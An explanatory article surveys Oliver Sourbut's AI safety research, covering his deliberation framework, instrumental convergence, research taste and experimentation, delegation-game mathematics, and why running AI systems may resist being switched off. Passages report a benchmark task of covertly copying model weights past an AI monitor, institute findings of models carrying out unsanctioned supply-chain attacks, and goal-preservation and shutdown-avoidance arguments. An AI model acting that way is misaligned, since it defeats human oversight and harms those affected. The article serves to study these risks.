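# Oliver Sourbut on AI for Human Epistemics, Agency and Cooperation

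## Sourbut's career and his account of agency

Oliver (Oly) Sourbut is an AI safety researcher at the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) in London, a small organisation that looks for new ways to reduce large-scale risks, partly by using AI to help people reason and cooperate. According to his MATS profile, he was a senior data scientist and software engineer before he entered the field in 2021–22 through MATS (then SERI MATS), a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers. According to his forum profile, he began a doctorate in AI at Oxford in 2022. He later worked on loss-of-control risk at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute.

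His public work, much of it co-authored, deals with what agency consists of, the risks of autonomous AI, the mathematics of handing decisions to AI systems, and AI tools for shared knowledge. An *agent* is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of some end, whether a person, a company or a piece of software. The word often also implies acting on behalf of someone else, the *principal*. *Alignment* is how far the preferences of two or more parties agree, such as those of a person and the AI system working for them. *Epistemics* is how people, alone or together, form, check and share beliefs.

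### Propose, promote, act

The account of agency dates from June 2022, when Sourbut posted "Deliberation, Reactions, and Control" on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. He avoids the word "agent" there because it carries too many connotations, and asks instead what kind of procedure runs inside a system that seems to pursue goals. His answer is *deliberation*, by which he means any part of a decision procedure that combines three steps:

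- *Propose*: S → Δ{X}. The input is the current state S, meaning whatever information the process has about its situation. The output is a collection of candidate proposals X, with at least one member. The symbol Δ allows for chance: the same state may yield different candidates on different occasions.
- *Promote*: S → {X} → {V}. This step takes the state and the candidates and attaches a weighting V to each candidate. Often V is just a number. It need not be: in a committee it may matter who voted which way, as well as how many did.
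- *Act*: {X × V} → A. This step turns the weighted candidates into activity A in the world.

Sourbut illustrates the scheme with a sketch of a robot. The robot's state includes a fairly rich picture of its surroundings, and from this state it generates two proposals, to hand over an ice cream or a grenade. The Promote step strengthens the ice cream proposal and weakens the grenade proposal. The Act step then has two parts. The robot opts for one proposal and discards the other, and its motors carry out the choice. Sourbut calls systems of this kind "optive".

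Natural selection follows the same three steps but never selects a single proposal. Mutation supplies the proposals, which are variants of existing genomes. Survival and reproduction are both the weighting and the action, so those two steps happen together. If a tenth of a population carries a variant that yields 50 per cent more offspring, about 14 per cent of the next generation will carry it. The other variants remain, with slightly less weight, and the next round starts from the new mixture. Sourbut calls this kind of process "promotive", and he treats opting for one proposal as the extreme case in which every other weight falls to zero. He suspects that more sophisticated deliberators often reweight too.

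In the companion post, *Deliberation Everywhere*, he applies the scheme to other systems. Gradient descent, the last row below, is the standard method for training neural networks. It repeatedly nudges the network's settings in the direction that most reduces its error.

| System | Proposals | Weighting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing plant | Tendrils reaching in various directions | Firmness of support, amount of light | Growth and coiling in the good spots |
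| Ant colony | Paths of individual foragers | Each forager's guess at the quality of the food | Scent trails that draw in more workers |
| Parliament | Pass the motion, or do not | Debate | A vote, which other bodies then carry out |
| One step of gradient descent | A single update | None | The update itself |

An ant colony can compare options even if no individual ant does, so the deliberation belongs to the colony. Similarly, one animal may contain many separate deliberations.

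### Reactions, control and delegation

The gradient descent row is an example of what Sourbut calls a *reaction*, a deliberation with exactly one proposal. There is nothing to compare, so the Promote step doesn't affect the outcome. A thermostat and a Venus flytrap snapping shut both react in this sense.

When a system's activity leaves its own procedure essentially intact, the procedure runs again, and Sourbut calls this repetition *control*. A catalyst, for example, comes out of its reaction unchanged and can take part in another, whereas rusting uses up the iron and leaves nothing that could react in the same way again. A thermostat is a reactive controller, while an ant colony is a deliberative one, because it compares several paths and survives to compare more.

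In *You Only Get One Shot*, a short related post, Sourbut bases this account on the "actor-moment" rather than the more usual agent that persists through time. An actor-moment takes one action and then becomes part of the world's history. A persisting agent is a chain of these moments, each of which helps determine the next. On this view, updating one's memory is a mild form of self-modification, and self-modification is one way of engineering a successor.

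A chain can also branch. One deliberation may set off several others like itself (replication) or deliberations of a different kind (delegation). Genes do both. They copy themselves, and they build bodies whose nerves and muscles perform most of the tasks needed to get the genes copied. A person who decides to walk somewhere also delegates, since the intention governs a routine for placing the feet, and that routine governs the individual muscles. Bureaucracies are layered in the same way.

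### What makes a deliberator strong

A deliberator is stronger, relative to a given goal, if its Propose step produces better candidates, its Promote step tracks the goal more faithfully, or it has more computation and can consider more candidates. Sourbut offers no formula for trading these off. Under the "good regulator" theorem of cybernetics, the best possible controller is equivalent to one that models the relevant parts of its environment perfectly. The theorem leaves out limits on computation, and Sourbut knew of no counterpart for systems with such limits.

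Sourbut thinks that most discussions of goal-directed systems focus on how candidates are evaluated and neglect where they come from. His main evidence, in *Deliberation Everywhere*, is a comparison between gradient descent and natural selection. Although natural selection tests a vast number of variants in parallel and gradient descent tests no alternatives, under the right conditions they arrive at similar results, with gradient descent using far fewer resources. Sourbut's explanation is that mutations are close to random noise, whereas the gradient is a very good guess at which way to move.

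The comparison only partly supports him. Computing a gradient means working out how every small change would affect the score, so that one proposal already involves a good deal of evaluation. The example does show that knowledge of the goal can enter at the first step and make the second almost redundant.

Sourbut's comparison of moss with climbing plants is a cleaner example. Both search for light along the same tree trunks, in the same two or three dimensions, but climbing plants reach it much faster. Their tendrils grow upwards by default, lean towards light and tend not to double back, while moss spreads more or less at random. He concedes that he does not know whether climbing plants also evaluate better, and he gives no measurements.

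Proposals also matter for a statistical reason. Sourbut notes that a good selector can add a few standard deviations of quality by picking the best of many candidates, but that the returns diminish rapidly. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 candidates lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Past the first few dozen candidates, a better source usually helps more than a longer list. He emphasizes proposals again in his later writing on research taste, the learned ability to think up, choose and refine informative experiments.

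### Instrumental convergence restated

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that very different goals favour the same means, such as self-preservation and gaining resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it a central argument for worrying about advanced AI. They argued that a machine might resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it could not achieve that goal once it was off.

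Sourbut starts with a single actor-moment, which has one action, limited knowledge and limited time to think, rather than with the familiar version's agent that has a future to protect. If that one action cannot reliably achieve the deliberator's goal, or if later refinement would bring the goal closer, then, other things equal, the deliberator can expect more success from actions that bring about further deliberators with the same orientation and leave them well placed to act.

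Self-preservation is one way of doing this, because the later deliberator is then the same system. Other ways are keeping one's goals fixed, making copies and delegating to something quite different. If a successor with the right orientation is worth having, a stronger one is worth more. Memory, learning, experiment, extra computation and gathering resources, already listed as ways of being stronger, are therefore all means of improving later deliberations.

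The restatement thus treats Bostrom's separate items as cases of one thing. It also implies that a system gains nothing from its own continuation, as far as its goal goes, if a successor would pursue that goal equally well. Talk of "survival" tends to hide this. Anyone looking for signs of instrumental convergence in an AI system should therefore watch what it does for its copies and delegates, as well as whether it resists shutdown. Sourbut suggests that artificial agents may be better able to work through copies and delegates than the durable, self-contained animals that evolution has mostly produced.

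However, he considers it a separate question whether a given system would discover these strategies or be able to act on them. He also thinks the step from "a successor" to "a better successor" could fail if it proves impossible to delegate reliably, that is, to make something more capable that still pursues the same end.

### Objections

Since a reaction counts as a deliberation, the scheme covers everything. Sourbut gives the example of a rock, which always "proposes" to do what a rock would do, and he admits that the framing feels vacuous to some extent. In *Deliberation Everywhere* he answers a related charge, that it is arbitrary to read an algorithm into a colony or a plant. He argues that such a description is justified by its ability to predict behaviour. For an ant colony in almost any garden, the food-search algorithm roughly predicts what happens if someone moves the food. Neither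 the algorithm nor the word "ant" would be useful for describing a colony placed on the surface of the sun.

That is a reasonable test, and the rock fails it, because "does what a rock would do" adds no predictions to those of physics. The scheme is informative when a system has several proposals and one can ask separately where they come from and how the system weighs them. Even then, the classification depends heavily on the level of description. Sourbut classes a step of gradient descent as a reaction, but in a footnote he treats the loop around it as a deliberation between "step again" and "stop". He offers the examples as informal readings and reports no experiment. He writes that the real test is whether other people can use or criticise the ideas.

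Two papers by other critics dispute parts of the general thesis of instrumental convergence, which Sourbut restates. Both address Bostrom's version rather than Sourbut's.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. A function D scores each possible world W by how well it satisfies Sia. Gallow draws these scores independently at random, each from a distribution symmetric around the same expected score. Sia picks the act A with the highest expected utility, the sum over all worlds of D(W) · P_A(W), where P_A(W) is the probability of W given A. Between any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Three biases appear when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or makes a series of choices.

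One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. It can be slight. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 per cent instead of a third each. Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose that Sia can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to get the first prize. The three possible outcomes have independent scores, and two times in three the best one requires keeping the desires. The last bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait and choose from nine others, today's is the favourite only one time in ten.

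Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. A preference for having later choices can even work against survival. For example, an agent may well play Russian roulette if it gets a new decision after each round and none if it declines to play.

Sourbut's claim is conditional, and choosing desires at random leaves out the condition. Gallow describes an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible and would waste time by hoarding resources. Sourbut can agree, because that goal gains little from extra rounds of deliberation. Gallow's model also treats each act as a probability distribution over worlds with unrelated scores, so it can't represent an act that makes Sia better at getting whatever she happens to want, which is the kind of act Sourbut's argument is about. The two broadly agree on the preservation of goals.

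But the condition limits his argument, because Sourbut does not show how many of the goals an AI system might have would meet it. Gallow also objects that self-improvement may leave more to chance, because an agent cannot easily foresee what it will choose once it has become cleverer. Sourbut has the same worry about reliable delegation, but he sets it aside with the phrase "other things equal" and does not resolve it.

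The second paper disputes the case for goal preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take the means, it no longer has the goal. In their example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up that goal on Monday night and turns cake down on Tuesday. They argue that she is never irrational about means.

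Critics in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replied that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday, when she gives up the goal even though she can see that keeping it is necessary to achieve it. One critic expressed the disagreement in symbols, as a difference between two kinds of agent. The first maximises E[Σ V₀(sₜ)], which scores every future state sₜ by the values V₀ that the agent holds when it chooses. The second maximises E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)], which scores each state by the values the agent will hold at that time. Only the first agent has reason to protect its values. The second would do best to adopt values that are very easy to satisfy.

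Sourbut's version fits the first formula almost by construction. An actor-moment has no later self whose values could take over the scoring, so it can only score the future from its present point of view. His claim is also weaker than the one the paper rejects. He speaks of greater expected success and makes no claim about what rationality requires. In the same discussion, Southan accepted that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely and disputed only that rationality requires it. Whether the AI systems people build will score the future in the first way or the second remains an open empirical question.

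Other critics question whether agents will do something just because it would help them achieve a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that certain things would make many goals easier to achieve, that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them, and that they would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, arguing that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, since one cannot always rank an agent's options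 by power without knowing its final goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Sourbut's restatement belongs with the first of Thorstad's three claims, the easiest to defend and the least alarming. To get from the first claim to the third, one would need to know what else a system values and how much, and Sourbut says in the 2022 post that he gives little attention to how a system's goals are determined.

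## Risk from autonomous AI and the pace of AI research

The danger from an autonomous AI system depends on its abilities as well as its goals. Forecasters disagree about how quickly those abilities will grow once AI systems do most AI research. Sourbut's main contribution to that debate is a 2025 essay, "You Can't Skip Exploration", in which he argues that intelligence can make experiments more efficient but cannot replace them.

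### Why experiments remain necessary

Sourbut uses *exploration* to mean acting in order to find out how the world works. Examples include laboratory research, a start-up trying out a product, and a child learning to walk. How much people learn this way depends on how many experiments they run, how much general insight they draw from each one, and how informative the experiments are. The essay is mostly about the last of these.

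Sourbut imagines a researcher who thinks inhumanly fast, reasons better than anyone alive and has the whole world's general knowledge. Even this researcher wouldn't know how a new material behaves if nobody had yet found out. Better reasoning will help the researcher choose better tests, so fewer may be enough, but somebody still has to run them. A perfect simulation would be a partial exception, because the experiments could run inside it, but building one takes a good deal of earlier evidence about the thing it simulates.

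Sourbut argues that informative experiments come largely from research taste, which amounts to the Propose and Promote steps of his earlier account with information as the goal. He holds that people acquire taste through experience of experiments in a particular field. General habits such as open-mindedness carry over between fields, but experts who switch almost always need to know the new field in some depth before they contribute. People can pass on part of this experience through textbooks, laboratory notes and interviews, but much of the rest stays tacit.

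Thinking longer about a plan also helps, but in a forum comment Sourbut tentatively says that the benefit of extra thinking falls off sharply until new feedback arrives from the world. He describes taste as a stock that loses value as a field advances, because researchers enter territory where their old hunches are less reliable. An AI system that absorbed every textbook and expert interview would therefore get a one-time boost, which would then fade.

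Sourbut gives no equation, but a simple one captures the idea. Let T be the stock of taste, E the number of experiments per month, g the taste gained from each experiment and k the fraction of the stock that each experiment makes obsolete by moving the field forward. Then

dT/dt = E(g − kT),

and T levels off at g/k, whatever the value of E. More experiments bring a newcomer to that level sooner but do not raise it. To raise it, a researcher must learn more from each experiment or learn things that stay useful for longer. Sourbut lists both among the unknowns that matter most: how efficiently a system acquires taste, and how far taste generalises within a field.

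### Consequences for forecasts

Some forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then do so faster. Sourbut doesn't deny that this could happen, but he wants forecasters to account for the computing power and time that experiments take, and for how quickly AI systems gain research taste.

Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments. If everything else becomes s times faster, and better taste cuts the experimental time by a factor m, the whole project speeds up by

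1 / (w/m + (1 − w)/s).

With w at one half, thinking and coding 100 times faster makes the project just under twice as fast. If better taste also halves the experimental time, the speed-up is almost fourfold. Faster thinking alone therefore soon reaches a limit, which better taste raises. This is a much stronger objection to forecasts that treat intelligence as the only input than to forecasts in which AI systems acquire excellent taste.

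Sourbut sees no clear ceiling on AI systems' research taste. Copies of a system can share observations directly, and together they could see far more experiments than any human expert sees in a lifetime. In a forum exchange, he addressed the claim that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, likely to emerge well after AI systems can carry experiments out. He said the skill requires at least one of three things: much more experimental experience, a superhuman ability to learn taste from little experience, or extreme amounts of deliberation on top of weak taste. He thought the claim relied on the first and assumed that experience could come only from running more experiments. He suggested that existing research logs and interviews might supply enough, though the AI system would then be competing with an organisation's human staff, whose experience is larger and mostly tacit.

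### Fields where trials are cheap

When he wrote the essay, Sourbut knew of no benchmark that measured how well general AI systems explore. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured something close to this ability. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second, fixed AI agent, called the Coder, writes and runs the programs. The eight tasks come from AI development, such as selecting training data, and each run may use up to 40 hours on a single high-end processor. At least two human experts, from a group of 24, also attempted each task using the same Coder, and the model's results are compared with the best human attempt.

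Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models in the study. It matched the experts' scores with less than half the computing time, a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. The best models have therefore overtaken expert taste on short, well-defined AI tasks, and Sourbut's 2025 remark about the "default taste-weakness" of AI systems no longer holds for such tasks.

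Other results from the same study are relevant to the details of his argument. To test the effect of extra thinking, Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, and the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, is too wide to show whether returns diminish sharply.

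Thinking can also replace an experiment if the thinker can predict the result. The models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, and the best have closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that noise makes unavoidable. On the current trend, models would close 90 per cent of that gap by about October 2030. This is the most direct challenge to Sourbut's position, though the forecasts drew on the results of earlier experiments in the same run.

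Feedback still mattered. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that, which the models mostly did not do. None of 540 model submissions contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

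Jaffe and Sherburn then put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when superintelligence will arrive. The model's probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which improving taste alone keeps progress accelerating, rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in frontier research as on their small tasks. The model also ties taste to general capability. Sourbut holds in a forum comment that taste is not "a generic capacity" but comes from experience of the world, which is a reason to doubt that link. If he is right, fast growth in taste on cheap experiments may not carry over to research in which each trial takes weeks and thousands of processors.

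Some problems in alignment research also give fast feedback. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tested it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The comparison group was 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

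The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people proposed ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates its score. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest.

A second comparison is more relevant to Sourbut's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. Sourbut puts great weight on the quality of proposals, but a better-informed starting point made no visible difference here. When a trial takes half an hour, an agent can recover from a mediocre first idea by trying many others. Sourbut's own list of factors would allow throughput to substitute for taste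 in this way.

### Fields where trials are slow or hard to judge

Much safety research has no score to optimise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for such research before anyone carries them out. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points and whose raters were strongly confident. Other researchers agreed with the raters' preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

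With 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The human figure is also limited, because agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent before discussion and filtering, and the answer key consists of their opinions, since nobody ran the proposed projects. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered view.

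*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers from 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature of four research areas up to 2025. They chose the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper fared worst, which suggests that they were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

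These results fit Sourbut's claim that taste depends on feedback, but they don't prove it. The models in *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* had to judge or plan without trying anything, whereas those in *TasteVal* could revise their plans after each result. The difference in scores may come as much from the kind of skill tested as from the field.

In the natural sciences, the evidence comes from scientists' own reports. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). The scientists also reported substantial demand for checking AI output. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less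 in the laboratory.

Sourbut's argument implies that the backlog will grow if AI speeds up the production of ideas more than the testing of them. However, the survey does not count discoveries, and a longer list may partly consist of ideas that nobody would have bothered to write down before. The division between fast and slow fields is also not permanent. Sourbut expects AI research to draw investment into robotics, sensors and simulation, all of which would make trials cheaper.

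Alignment research may fall on the slow side of that division. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, which would make each trial long and expensive. Capability research, where feedback is easier to get, could then pull ahead. They suggest training models to forecast which interventions will work, so that researchers can reserve these trials for the most promising ones.

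### Why a running system may be hard to switch off

If capability pulls ahead, people may need to stop a system they do not fully understand. In 2023 officials at the British Foreign Office asked Sourbut whether one could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous, and he wrote up his answer as *Un-unpluggability*. *Un-unpluggability* describes six properties that make any system hard to stop, whether or not it has goals of its own. Arguments from instrumental convergence, by contrast, concern a system's motive for avoiding shutdown.

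| Property | How it hinders shutdown | Sourbut's suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid gains in power | Nobody can react in time | Build cautiously; faster shutdown mechanisms help a little |
| Imperceptibility | Nobody notices the power or the harmful ends until too late | Better tools for understanding a model's inner workings; limits on high-impact uses of opaque systems |
| Robustness | No single failure stops the system | None that he can see clearly |
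| Dependence | Shutdown would hurt people who rely on the system, and they resist it | Avoid relying on unproven systems; plan how to cope without them |
| Defence | The system can deter or fight off attempts to stop it, by force, persuasion or legal protection | Stronger security and fewer weapon stockpiles |
| Expansion | The system copies itself or grows faster than people can contain it | Monitor and license computing resources before this happens |

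Any one of these can be enough, and they can arise without the system planning them. Engineers build software with backups so that it survives a power failure, and customers come to depend on a product because it is useful. Sourbut expected dependence to be the first serious obstacle, and thought that emotional attachment and misplaced concern for the welfare of AI systems might matter as much as economic need. He therefore saw large risks in letting people perceive AI systems as friends, partners or pets.

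Dependence also raises the question of which "we" would do the unplugging. If a shutdown would take away one group's livelihood but protect another from an uncertain danger, the two may never agree, as the long dispute over fossil fuels illustrates. A commenter on the post imagined society first coming to rely on many narrow AI systems, with a more general AI later taking over their role. Sourbut called this plausible.

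The post is a checklist supported by analogies and gives no probabilities. Its usefulness depends on whether people can measure these properties in real systems before the properties become a problem.

### Measuring replication and loss of control

Expansion is one of the easier properties to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Sourbut worked on autonomous systems, built a benchmark for it called RepliBench, released in spring 2025. According to AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), the team split autonomous replication into the smaller abilities it would require and wrote 50 tasks to cover them, many using imitation websites and networks. One task tests whether a system can secretly copy out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, while an AI monitor watches it do a legitimate job.

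Testing abilities separately gives early warning by showing which ones are still missing, but it is weaker evidence of whether a system could complete the whole sequence. A system that succeeds at each of five independent steps 80 per cent of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time. However, a real system may be able to retry a failed step or get help from a person, in which case the separate scores would understate the danger.

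Results from early 2025 are also a poor guide to current models. In May 2026 AISI reported that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. In March it had introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI agents can break out of the sealed software environments meant to contain them.

In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber evaluations. In October it published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. These findings show that loss of control is no longer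 only hypothetical and that evaluators need secure test environments as well as good tests, though none of them came from tests of self-replication.

### Preparations with long lead times

Some strategists propose leaving hard problems to later, more capable AI systems. In a forum comment on one such proposal, Sourbut called the prospect both exciting and bewildering. He was most willing to accept it for strategic questions, which depend almost entirely on thinking. Other preparations need inputs besides thought and have built-in delays. Postponing them seems risky to him, especially if the later stages of AI progress are fast.

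His main example of work that may need an early start is biological monitoring and defence. The reason, according to the essay on exploration, is that new vaccines, sterilisation methods and ways of detecting pathogens all require experiments. An advanced AI system might design them quickly, but people would still have to test them, and presumably manufacture and install them. Sourbut's other examples are coalition-building and spreading well-informed views on important topics. He would also like more research on emerging technological threats, so that people can work out which preparations have to begin now.

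## Cooperation among people and AI agents

An AI system that does what its user wants can still cause problems when it interacts with other people's systems. For example, two self-driving cars may choose the same road and create a jam. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) analysed such situations mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a *delegation game*, several principals each hand all their decisions to their own agent. The agents interact, and principals and agents may value the outcome differently.

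According to the paper's contribution statement, Hammond conceived the initial direction, which all three authors then developed. Sourbut proved most of the bounds, and Hammond proved most of the results on estimating the measures from data. Sourbut and Hammond produced most of the final experiments, and Wood contributed to the early ones.

### Two cars and two roads

In the paper's example, each car can take route A, a motorway, or route B, a beach road. Route A is worth 6 to a car and route B is worth 2. If both cars take the same route, congestion costs each of them 3 on A or 2 on B. The payoffs, with the first car's listed first, are:

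| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

A car gets a higher payoff on route A whatever the other car does. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the other takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes B. Both cars therefore take A and get 3 each, but they would average 4 if they took different routes. The difference of 1 is their *welfare regret*, the gap between the best outcome the group could have reached and the one it got.

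Neither car has made a mistake, and the passengers lose out even if each car's goals exactly match its passenger's. If the cars tossed a coin each morning for the motorway, each would get 4 on average, but they would need a way to agree on this and keep to it. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind the regret comes arbitrarily close to the full range between the best and worst payoffs, even though every agent is perfectly aligned and plays perfectly.

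Even an average of 4 is less than the 6 each car would get if it had the motorway to itself. Greater skill cannot close this gap, because the cars have incompatible goals.

### Measuring alignment and capability

The paper separates *control* (whether each agent does what its principal wants) from *cooperation* (whether the agents work well together). Either can fail because preferences differ or because agents lack ability, so there are four measures, each from 0 to 1. In the definitions below, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

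| Measure | What it captures | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment (IA) | Similarity between an agent's preferences and its principal's | 1 minus half the distance between their standardised utilities |
| Individual capability (IC) | How well an agent responds to what the others do | 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the range between its worst and best replies that the agent misses |
| Collective alignment (CA) | Similarity among the agents' preferences | 1 minus the average distance between each agent's preferences and the group's welfare, with stronger preferences counting for more |
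| Collective capability (CC) | How far agents overcome selfish incentives and failures to coordinate | The welfare they gain over the worst equilibrium, as a share of the most that perfect cooperation could add |

Utilities are numbers that represent preferences, and their units are arbitrary. A car that values the four outcomes at 3, 6, 2 and 0 behaves exactly like one that values them at 35, 65, 25 and 5. Subtracting one list from the other would wrongly suggest a large disagreement. Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a central value from each list and divide the result by its overall size. In their experiments, the central value is the average, and the size is the square root of the sum of squares. Two standardised lists are identical if and only if the preferences are the same.

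Suppose a passenger likes the beach as much as the car likes the motorway, and assigns 6 to an empty beach road, 3 to a crowded one, 2 to an empty motorway and 0 to a crowded one. The distance between the passenger's and the car's standardised scores is about 1.63, so their individual alignment is 1 − 1.63/2, or about 0.18. Exactly opposite preferences score 0, and uncorrelated preferences score about 0.29 rather than 0.5.

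The two cars have a collective alignment of about 0.35. Each has an individual capability of 1 because it plays its best reply to the other, but their collective capability is 0 because they end up in the only equilibrium. It would be 1 if they split up. Individual capability has to describe how a car would play on its own. Otherwise, a car that takes B for the group's sake would count as incompetent, because it gets 2 when it could have had 3.

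Shared preferences do not guarantee cooperation either. In *Cooperation and Alignment in Delegation Games*, a post that accompanies the paper, Sourbut (2024) imagines two prehistoric groups that share all their food. If both hunt, they can catch a mammoth, for a score of 10. If both gather fruit, they score 2, and if only one hunts, they score 1. Their collective alignment is perfect, yet a group that expects the other to gather does better by gathering too.

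### The bound on welfare regret

The paper's main theorem combines the measures into an upper limit on how much the principals lose:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r\*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R(σ)

A hat marks a quantity that belongs to the principals. The left-hand side is their welfare regret, the best average welfare they could have had minus what they get when the agents play σ. The right-hand side has three parts:

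- *Misalignment.* This part adds up each agent's misalignment with its principal, weighted by m̂ᵢ, the strength of that principal's preferences. There are n principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance.
- *The agents' failures.* The difference w₀ − w_ε is the harm that individual mistakes can do, since w₀ is the worst equilibrium among flawless agents and w_ε the worst among the actual ones. The next term is the loss from failing to cooperate, where w⋆ is the agents' best possible welfare. The factor r\* converts the agents' welfare into the principals' units.
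- *The remainder.* R(σ) depends on collective alignment and on *calibration*, meaning whether the agents' joint choices weigh each party as the principals' own welfare measure does. It can be zero if either is perfect.

If each car's goals exactly match its passenger's, the misalignment term and the remainder are both zero. The cars make no individual mistakes and do not cooperate at all, so the limit is 4 − 3 = 1, exactly what the passengers lose.

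A companion result puts an upper limit on the gap between the best possible welfare and the ideal in which everyone gets their favourite outcome. This limit is lower for groups that are more collectively aligned. For the cars, the gap is 2 and the limit is 2.83.

Individual mistakes can do more damage in a group than they would alone. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, for any error rate above zero, there is a game in which agents that make no mistakes reach the ideal outcome, while agents with that error rate may end up with almost the worst. In many other games, mistakes do much less damage.

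### Why perfect agents may still fall short

In the post, Sourbut writes that he and his co-authors expected perfect cooperation and perfect alignment to guarantee the best total outcome for the principals. Without also assuming calibration, they could prove only that the outcome would be Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

Changing the car example shows why. Suppose the second passenger has the same preferences as the second car but feels everything twice as strongly. Driving alone on the motorway is worth 12 to this passenger, and driving alone on the beach road is worth 4. The cars now cooperate perfectly and split up, but each still counts the motorway as 6, so they are indifferent about who gets it. If the first car takes it, the passengers average (6 + 4)/2 = 5. If the second car takes it, they average (2 + 12)/2 = 7. Both results are Pareto-optimal,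 but the first leaves a regret of 2, all of which falls in the remainder R.

To correct this, the cars would have to give passengers the same weights as the welfare measure, and somebody has to choose that measure. No neutral instrument exists for comparing the strength of two people's feelings, and a passenger would benefit from exaggerating. The post treats calibration as a question of fairness. The hunters might split the mammoth equally, or one group might refuse to hunt unless it gets most of the meat, and either arrangement could leave both groups better off than gathering fruit. The mathematics shows how the weights affect the result, but not which weights are fair.

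### Experiments and limits

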